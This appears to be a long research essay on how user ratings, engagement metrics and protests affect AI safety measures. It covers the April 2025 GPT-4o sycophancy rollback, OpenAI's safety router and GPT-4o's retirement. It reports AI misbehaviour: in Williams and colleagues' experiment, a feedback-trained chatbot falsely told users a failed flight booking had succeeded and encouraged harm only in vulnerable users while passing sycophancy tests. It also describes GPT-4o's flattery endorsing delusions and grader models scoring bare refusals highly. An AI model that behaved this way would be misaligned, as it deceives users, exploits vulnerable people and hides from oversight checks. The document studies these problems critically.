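People say they want a more protective AI than the one they reward. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what support they would want when discussing a personal problem. Participants valued emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued information about equally from both. Yet in the choice experiment, people who picked the flattering chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

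One explanation is that people want honesty in general but find it unpleasant in practice. Another is that they can't tell when they aren't getting it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who describe it this way still want an honest adviser and may think they have found one.

If people knowingly prefer flattery, a company that removes it can expect complaints however well it explains the change. If they instead mistake flattery for objectivity, pointing it out might change their ratings, although the blunt warning labels tested earlier lowered trust only a little.

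The evidence for the gap is weaker than it first appears, because the survey and the experiments involved different people and truthfulness is a much broader idea than any particular safety measure. None of the researchers asked people whether they wanted a specific safeguard, such as a filter on biology questions, and then had the same people use a chatbot with and without it, though that experiment would be fairly cheap to run.

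### Training a model on approval

These preferences can change a model even if the company reads no complaints, because it can train directly on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with small open models and users simulated by another language model. In each round, the simulated users gave some conversations with the chatbot a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings.

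Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use when users wanted encouragement. In another setting, it told users it had booked their flight when the booking had failed, and they gave it a thumbs-up because they couldn't see the error.

In a third version, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in the conversation and encouraged only them. It gave everyone else sensible advice, so it pleased both groups, whereas encouraging harm in every conversation would have displeased 98% of users. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't change.

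Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing this. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead began talking people out of their trips.

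The researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows how training responds to such users but not how common they are. Researchers at Meta have since run a milder version of the experiment with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta chatbot's replies would get a heart emoji from users. They used its predictions as a training signal, alongside separate signals for helpfulness and safety.

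In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with the most weight on getting hearts got 28% more. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so this was a rise from roughly 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. The increase was 9.7% for a version with a third of that weight. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often give a heart at the end of a chat, so the version with the most weight on hearts also began saying goodbye for no other reason.

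Helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the milder version and 16% in the stronger one. Safety scores also fell somewhat in both, even though the safety signal kept its full weight. Han and colleagues describe safety as largely maintained. They also found that the heart predictor gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Filtering such cases out of the predictor's training data made little difference.

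This is the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, with earning hearts as the easily measured task. The separate safety signal presumably reduced the losses but did not prevent them. Han and colleagues also suggest using predicted hearts, together with safety checks, to decide whether to release a new model. A company that did this could drop a protection before launch, and the public would never see a backlash or a reversal.

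However, training signals don't always match users' preferences. Zheng and colleagues tested six automated graders of the kind companies use in training. These often gave partial answers their lowest scores, and when the motive was malicious, several scored bare refusals above other responses, which made them stricter than the users.

### From a low rating to a cancelled subscription

None of these experiments measured whether people would cancel a subscription. The closest measure is dropout in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, where about 16% of the people given a chatbot didn't finish all 12 sessions. The dropout rate didn't differ detectably between the flattering, neutral and challenging versions. This result gives no sign that candour drives people away, but it is weak evidence because participants earned a $10 bonus for completing every session.

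Stated intentions are an even weaker guide. After a bare refusal, participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues rated their willingness to use the chatbot again at 2.5 out of 7, but they were judging an unfamiliar chatbot by one answer. A subscriber can weigh a refusal against hundreds of useful answers, and may have saved chats and work habits that make switching inconvenient.

Han and colleagues found that users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who enjoy chatbots probably both give more hearts and return more often. The A/B test could have shown whether the change being tested affected return visits, but the researchers reported only its effect on hearts.

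Average ratings also predict public complaints poorly. Suppose one safety measure lowers every user's satisfaction by 0.1 points, and another lowers it by 4 points for only 1% of users. The first reduces the average by 0.1 and the second by only 0.04, but the second is much more likely to provoke a lot of angry forum posts. None of the researchers asked participants whether they would complain publicly.

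Even a company that expects complaints may decide to accept them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's original biology classifier.

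## User ratings, return visits and the ChatGPT flattery rollback of April 2025

The people in those experiments were mostly judging a chatbot they had no other reason to use. Users of a live chatbot want something from it, and they leave records of how they react. They vote for one answer over another, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and choose whether to write another message or return the next day. A company can track all of this every day and train a model on it, although none of it is backlash.

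### What refusals cost in votes and further messages

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 single-request comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier distinguished refusals on ethical or safety grounds from refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to today's gold price, and from disclaimers, where a model states a reservation but still attempts the task.

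| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. Pasch suggests that people take an ethical refusal as a judgement on their motives. Another possible explanation is that the other model often invented its answer to questions like the price of gold, so the technical refusal deserved some of its votes.

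Pasch found that an ethical disclaimer lowered a model's chance of winning a user's vote by about 7 percentage points and an ethical refusal by about 37, after controlling for the competing models and the length and relevance of their answers. A company that followed these votes would have good reason to replace refusals with warnings. Such warnings can be almost cosmetic. One model in the data warned against gambling and then supplied the betting formula the user had asked for.

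The votes contain some information about which refusals are mistakes. About 70% of the ethical refusals responded to requests that OpenAI's moderation tool, an automated check for harmful content, did not flag. Many of these requests were harmless, such as those for jokes or ways to cheat in video games. Refusals of unflagged requests won 7% of the time, compared with 11% for flagged ones. But even refusals of flagged requests lost 43% of the time, so a model trained on these votes would learn to refuse almost all kinds of requests less often.

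Chatbot Arena probably exaggerates the penalty for refusing, because the other answer shows voters what the refusal withheld. Voters also lose nothing by voting against an answer, and doing so doesn't mean they would stop using the model.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to measuring departures. Chatbot output is partly random, so the same model may answer one request and refuse a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this randomness as a natural experiment, comparing how often users sent another message after an answer and after a refusal. The logs covered 15 models, some in two groups of conversations, and 13 of the model-group combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

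A company that compared users who were refused with everyone else could badly overestimate how much refusing drives users away, because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model answers. For Koala-13b, a small open model, that comparison showed a loss of 21 points, but matching similar requests reduced it to 3, which could be due to chance.

The number of further messages is also a questionable way to judge a safety measure. Someone who gives up after a refusal may be a disappointed student or a thwarted attacker, and researchers can't tell which from the logs. On one version of GPT-3.5, 78% of the messages users sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request, and an engagement chart would show those messages as continued interest. Both sets of logs came from research-related sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev measured only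 whether people continued the same conversation, not whether they cancelled a subscription.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

Managers can use these records to choose between finished versions of a model, and engineers can use them as a reward during training. OpenAI did both with the GPT-4o update it released on April 25, 2025.

The update included several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI explained a week later that these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

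A signal can lose influence without changing if another signal is given more weight. The numbers in this example are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its signals or their weights. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings carry 10% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, at 0.76 to 0.54. If they carry 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.64, and training starts to make flattery more likely.

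The switch happens when user approval reaches 37.5% of the weight. Three changes that each added 15 percentage points would be harmless alone but would pass that threshold together. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually but that the combination may have caused the flattery.

Users' preferences had also shaped GPT-4o before April. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a post by the blogger ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of the same name. According to the newspaper, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people liked them. Engineers therefore kept using the method, although some staff had warned that relying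 on it too much could make the model unsafe.

### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the company's pre-launch checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had already published guidelines against its models flattering people, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The fullest account of the decision is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

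Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off, a member of the team told the newspaper. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI confirmed the broad outline in its own account. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, although others were more concerned about changes in its tone and style, and the company launched it because the users who tried it had responded well. OpenAI didn't mention daily return visits in that account, so the employees are the only source for them.

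The testers had only an impression to set against numbers from real users. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this imbalance, which affected a protection before the public had seen the update. If HH had been a little less absurd, outsiders might never have learned that the check on flattery had weakened.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users immediately began posting examples of its flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the most famous one, in which ChatGPT told a user that a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and encouraged them to invest $30,000. VentureBeat (2025) described other cases in which ChatGPT congratulated a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions and gave what another user called an open endorsement of terrorism.

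By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It rewrote the system instructions that night and began the rollback on Monday. On Tuesday, according to Fortune (2025), chief executive Sam Altman said free users had the earlier version back and paying users should get it later that day. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions from before and after the change. Fortune reported that the earlier instructions included the line "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI didn't confirm that removing this line was part of the fix.

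The A/B tests looked good, but the public reaction was very bad. One reason may be that people in an A/B test see only answers to their own questions. Someone with a bad business idea may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, but strangers who see the screenshot can tell that the praise is worthless. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI instead blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which could miss users who enjoy a compliment at first but find the flattery irritating after a few days.

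The complaints may also have come from an unrepresentative minority. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said after the rollback that some users had liked the outgoing, emoji-heavy version, especially for brainstorming and design. No published figures show how many. The rollback therefore shows that a loud group can push for more protection even while the company's measurements of ordinary users favour the existing model, but it doesn't prove that most users wanted a more candid chatbot.

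GPT-4o's flattery was unusually easy to criticize. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, wrote at the time that people were discussing the problem only because GPT-4o was so bad at being a sycophant. Subtler flattery would produce fewer funny screenshots, and users might rate it just as highly.

### The version that came back

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, released in late March, and point out that GG was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. The company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

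Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, noted that GG had just reached second place on the public-vote leaderboard of LM Arena, the site Pasch studied under an earlier name. OpenAI then kept GG as the default for about a month.

Some of the people at greatest risk were not complaining. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received a stream of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. Measured by return visits, someone who spent hours every day discussing a delusion with ChatGPT would have counted as a success.

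The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened with a more candid model. But they suggest that complaints about HH, the version OpenAI rolled back, led to only a partial fix, which removed the most obvious flattery and left a milder form in use.

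Earlier research had suggested that heavy use might be a bad sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although lonely or troubled people may use it more. Safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm.

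### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its account of May 2, OpenAI promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each launch;
- let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to test for sycophancy has the best evidence of follow-through. By August 2025, OpenAI had reported that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, after promising in its first statement on the rollback to refine its training methods to steer the model away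 from sycophancy. Training on that score makes the improvement somewhat harder to interpret, because a model can learn to score well with a particular grader without becoming equally candid in cases the grader misses.

OpenAI later added tests for related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that an update on October 3 had reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, and psychiatrists at Stanford University judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

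OpenAI only partly kept its promise about communication. In March 2026, its *Model Release Notes* included a change as small as a reduction in teasing phrases at the end of answers, whereas in March 2025 the company had announced GG in a single tweet. A voice update in June 2025 came with a section on known limitations, but the brief notes on later changes of tone have none.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has ever blocked a launch because of a tester's impression, since an unreleased model leaves no public trace. GPT-5's colder manner suggests that the company would accept some loss of approval, though it hasn't published how users rated the model before launch. The release notes don't mention any early trial by volunteers, but OpenAI had promised one only "in some cases". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) observed in July that the company had not published technical details of its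 fixes or arranged independent verification.

OpenAI made one small rollback without relying on public complaints. In June 2025, it withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. Usage data can therefore protect users as well as expose them to harm, provided the company already measures the relevant problem. In April, OpenAI had been measuring approval and return visits, but not flattery.

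### When the safer model drew fewer people

OpenAI still had an incentive to please users after the rollback. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

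Turley's message shows that managers worried about GPT-5's appeal, but it doesn't show that its safety features caused the problem. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in its abilities, its tone and the way it assigned requests to models, and Google was becoming a stronger competitor. OpenAI disputes that it wants people to use ChatGPT as much as possible. Its spokesperson said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

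In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, explain that these signals included the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Training on this feedback had also greatly increased daily use, which one person who had worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this training and could keep the benefits.

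That is plausible, because OpenAI now had tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance that it had lacked in April. These tests would probably catch another HH, but they are less certain to catch some other habit that users reward and nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI was also under growing pressure to find such habits. ChatGPT missed the company's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was still struggling to keep subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

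## The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it retired eight older models in ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Once an account had GPT-5, the old models disappeared from its menu, and old GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. GPT-4o remained available only through the API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software.

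The next day, OpenAI staff took questions on Reddit, and complaints filled the thread. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some subscribers missed GPT-4o's supportive, even complimentary manner, and others said they had cancelled. Around noon in California, Altman replied that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

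At first, subscribers had to turn on a setting to see GPT-4o. On August 12, OpenAI made it a standard option for every paying tier, VentureBeat reported, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also called the sudden withdrawal a mistake in a post that Platformer quoted.

Free users didn't get GPT-4o back, but they did get a friendlier GPT-5, because Altman promised to make its personality warmer, though less divisive than GPT-4o's. OpenAI was trying to restore the warmth that people missed without restoring the dependence. In October, it revised its published rules for model behaviour to discourage language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-5.1 brought a more conversational tone in November, along with presets such as Friendly and Candid, and users gained separate controls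 for warmth and enthusiasm in December.

### Was the removal a safety measure?

OpenAI justified the change by citing convenience and quality. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess" and said GPT-5 had been built to surpass GPT-4o in every respect. Willison adds that many people had never switched away from GPT-4o and so hadn't seen what newer models could do.

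Days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Its own tests also showed that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

Even so, safety was probably not the main motive for removing GPT-4o. OpenAI removed eight models together, including reasoning models that didn't share GPT-4o's reputation for flattery. It kept GPT-4o in the API and agreed within about a day to return it to subscribers, without announcing any new safeguard for them. A company that believed the model was dangerous would presumably have been slower to return it.

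The switch may still have protected users while burdening them, although nobody has measured how much harm it prevented. OpenAI hadn't presented it as a safety measure, so hardly anyone had a reason to defend it that week.

The people who went back to GPT-4o were probably more attached to it than most users, since they paid for a subscription and chose it over the new default. Restoring the model for this small group may therefore have brought back a disproportionate share of the risk.

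### The safety router

On August 26, two weeks after GPT-4o's full return, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. The case appears in a Japanese log of AI incidents, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what").

A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's tests had found that these slower models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

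The system routed one message at a time. When a subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o wrote something the router flagged as sensitive, a stricter model replied. GPT-4o could then answer the next message, so a conversation might change character for a single reply.

Users discovered in late September that the router was already running. A user's investigation, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), found that ChatGPT was sending some messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The technology site The Decoder reported that harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch in these tests, as did questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. A second hidden model seemed to handle requests that might involve illegal activity. One person's tests can't establish how often the router made mistakes, but they suggest that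 it reacted to much more than acute distress.

Subscribers were furious. One, quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". The charge of secrecy was partly unfair, because OpenAI had announced the plan on September 2. But it hadn't said that the router was now running, and ChatGPT didn't tell users when it switched models, even though Altman had promised in August that it would show which model was answering. Users also couldn't turn the router off.

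Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on September 28 by confirming that OpenAI had started testing the router, which he said applied to "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but this didn't help people who had no reason to suspect a switch. Turley's description of the trigger was much broader than the example of acute distress that OpenAI had given four weeks earlier.

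### What happened to the router

OpenAI kept the router but changed where it sent sensitive messages. On October 3, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5, and reported that it now handled distress as well as the slower reasoning version did. Sensitive messages from people using GPT-4o or GPT-5's automatic mode would now go to GPT-5 Instant. Users would get faster answers to these messages, but the answers still wouldn't come from GPT-4o, even for people who had chosen it.

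Users were still complaining in November, when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit. The post drew more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes within hours, according to The Decoder. People reported that the router had switched models when they vented about work or described fictional violence in a Dungeons & Dragons game. ChatGPT now showed users the switch by labelling at least some of these answers "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". Commenters asked OpenAI to let paying customers turn off the routing, and OpenAI replied that it had a lot of feedback to work on. Its release notes for the next three months don't mention an opt-out.

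On December 11, OpenAI stopped automatically routing questions to reasoning models for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the routing. OpenAI told Wired that free and Go users preferred the standard chat. Wired reported that the routing had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The Decoder's summary of that report added that the routing was expensive. Soon after GPT-5's launch, Altman had said that the routing had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

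The Decoder also pointed out that free and Go users had lost the feature that sent messages showing signs of distress to a more suitable model. That loss may have been small, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o anyway, and since October OpenAI had considered its fast model good enough for such messages. The new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, matched or beat the reasoning models on most of OpenAI's safety benchmarks, including those for mental health and emotional reliance. If those benchmarks are a good guide, most free users in distress got about as much protection from the default model as they would have from a switch. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the fast model may have done worse on some of them.

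Subscribers complained loudly about the router for months, but OpenAI kept it for them and removed automatic routing for free users. It did so mainly because of how free users behaved, though many of them probably didn't know the router existed. Their behavior put commercial pressure on OpenAI, but it wasn't a backlash, and complaints about the safety switches don't appear to have caused the removal.

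### The retirement of February 2026

In a livestream in late October 2025, Altman acknowledged that GPT-4o was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now. Questions about the model overwhelmed all others at the event, according to a Wall Street Journal report on its retirement republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Fifteen days is hard to call "plenty of notice", and it was shorter than the periods OpenAI set for other models. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 the previous November, OpenAI promised to keep GPT-5 for three months. In May 2026, it gave 90 days' notice to users of o3, another older model, and 30 days' notice to users of GPT-4.5.

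OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o mainly because newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, while the Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands.

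The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. Free users had no access, and subscribers had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If, hypothetically, 5% of users had a suitable subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. The router had also made GPT-4o less appealing for emotional conversations. Altman had said in August that how long the model stayed would depend on usage, but OpenAI's restrictions had helped reduce that usage.

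OpenAI's announcement didn't mention safety. But in internal meetings, officials said they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain, people briefed on the decision told the Journal. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI. They involved ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns and, in at least one case, killed another person. The plaintiffs' lawyers credited the lawsuits with pushing OpenAI to act.

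The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, said that GPT-4o was involved in most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected. This count doesn't show how much more dangerous GPT-4o was than other models, because it was the default model for most ChatGPT users until August 2025.

Users protested again when GPT-4o was retired. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and thousands of messages about the model arrived during Altman's appearance on a podcast. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users objected to the protections themselves, arguing that GPT-5.2 felt different partly because its guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

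Removing the model could also hurt people. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and called its removal "evil". Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, said some users might grieve as they would for a friend. The lawsuits and these testimonies describe individual cases, so they can't show whether the model prevented more harm than it caused.

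OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on schedule. Business and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still use it through the API. Some devoted users had already started building their own replacements through the API. These replacements presumably lacked ChatGPT's safety router, so the retirement may have left some of the most attached users with less protection than before.

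### Why the second removal held

The two removals differed in almost every way that might have affected the result.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Who lost access | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT, where it was the default for most | Paying users who still selected it, part of the 0.1% of users who chose it daily |
| Replacement | GPT-5, with a colder tone and a faulty router | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth and tone |
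| Protest | Angry Reddit threads and cancelled subscriptions | More than 20,000 petition signatures and thousands of messages to a podcast |
| Legal pressure | The parents' lawsuit came after the reversal | 13 lawsuits consolidated in California |
| Public reasons | A simpler product and a better model | Low usage and improved successors |
| Reported private safety reason | None | Difficulty containing harm |
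| Result | Back for paying users within days | Removal held |

A weaker protest probably isn't the explanation. The campaign in February was well organised, and OpenAI had expected it. According to the Journal, staff had discussed how to announce the retirement respectfully.

The protesters could cost OpenAI less money in February than in August. In August, the company had upset people across its whole customer base in the same week that GPT-4o's replacement was malfunctioning. By February, it could estimate its potential losses fairly well. If GPT-4o had 100,000 remaining users, each paying $20 a month, and all of them cancelled, OpenAI would lose about $2 million a month. Some paid more, and there may have been several times as many of them, but most would probably not have cancelled.

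Meanwhile, the lawsuits had made the model more expensive to keep, because they attached named plaintiffs and possible damages to harms that OpenAI might once have overlooked. This fits the prediction that protections survive better when the people harmed are identifiable. It also suggests that companies can count some harms once somebody sues over them.

However, OpenAI might have kept GPT-4o retired even without the lawsuits. It retired GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5 on the same day, and GPT-5.1 a month later, as part of its routine replacement of older models. It has also backed down over a retirement with no obvious connection to safety, when in September 2025 it kept ChatGPT's older voice mode past a planned 30-day deadline because some users said it was special to them. OpenAI's response to a protest over an old model may therefore depend more on how many customers still use it, and how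 good the replacement is, than on whether removing it makes anyone safer.

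## Studies of the GPT-4o protest and of what had changed in the models

How much we can learn about safety from the GPT-4o protest depends on what people were objecting to. If they disliked GPT-5 because it flattered them less, they were opposing a protective change, whether or not they knew it. If they were mainly angry that OpenAI had given them no notice or choice, the company could have avoided much of the protest without giving up any protection. Researchers have since analysed tens of thousands of the protesters' posts, and others have tested whether the newer models are colder.

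### The first nine days

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X that used the protest's hashtag, #keep4o, between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% expressed dependence on it as a tool, and 6% expressed both. Nearly 59% contained none of the ten themes.

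The 13% figure is probably higher than the share of people who complained about disrupted work. Only 3.7% of posts received the code for productivity and automation. Most of the rest of the 13% seems to come from a code for feeling validated and understood, which is under the same heading in Lai's codebook. Some complaints about work were serious, though. One person who had used GPT-4o as a creative partner called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

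Loss of choice was more common than either. The two researchers also graded how strongly each post described it, and Lai compared their grades with an automatic search for phrases such as "no option" and "forced". The search found only about a tenth of the posts they had marked. Its published accuracy implies that they marked about 665 posts, or 45%. That includes mild cases, such as complaints that the model had changed without warning. About 23% of posts described the loss explicitly or as forced on users.

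Lai argues that this shared grievance turned individual complaints into a collective demand. Someone grieving for a companion and someone missing a work tool have little in common, but both can demand the right to choose. Of the posts that the automatic search flagged for loss of choice, 27.7% used rights language, such as "consent" or "democracy", compared with 14.9% of the rest. Language of grief and friendship was not detectably more common in the flagged posts. Rights language was most frequent in the posts with the most coercive wording, but there were only 31 of them.

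This is weak evidence about cause. The search missed most of the relevant posts, and its two word lists may overlap. Lai gives "removed without consent" as an example of coercive wording and "consent" as an example of rights language, so one phrase may have counted as both.

Lai offers a second explanation, based on Hirschman's distinction between leaving and complaining. Many users believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Moving to a rival chatbot wouldn't bring Rui back, so complaining was the only option left.

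Because a hashtag mostly attracts people who already agree with it, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) looked beyond the campaign to 668,063 Reddit posts from forums about AI chatbots. The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points around GPT-5's release, the worst result for any OpenAI release in the study. Complaints about lost features, forced upgrades, worse performance and inconsistent behaviour grew the most. The paper does not include limitations and censorship, a separate category, among the growing complaints it describes for GPT-5, though it reports that this category shrank after GPT-5.1 came out.

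Users can react harshly to a launch even when it involves no safety measure and no model is removed. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did worse than GPT-5, with a rise of 16 points, largely because heavy demand caused repeated errors and downtime.

### Eight months of posts

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that covers GPT-4o's first removal, the safety router and the model's final retirement. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, excluding replies. Wu then used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-4o, to filter out posts that were too unclear to classify and assign a main topic to each of the remaining 57,419.

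| Main topic | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and whether to trust it | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Organising the campaign | 10.9% |
| Users' rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
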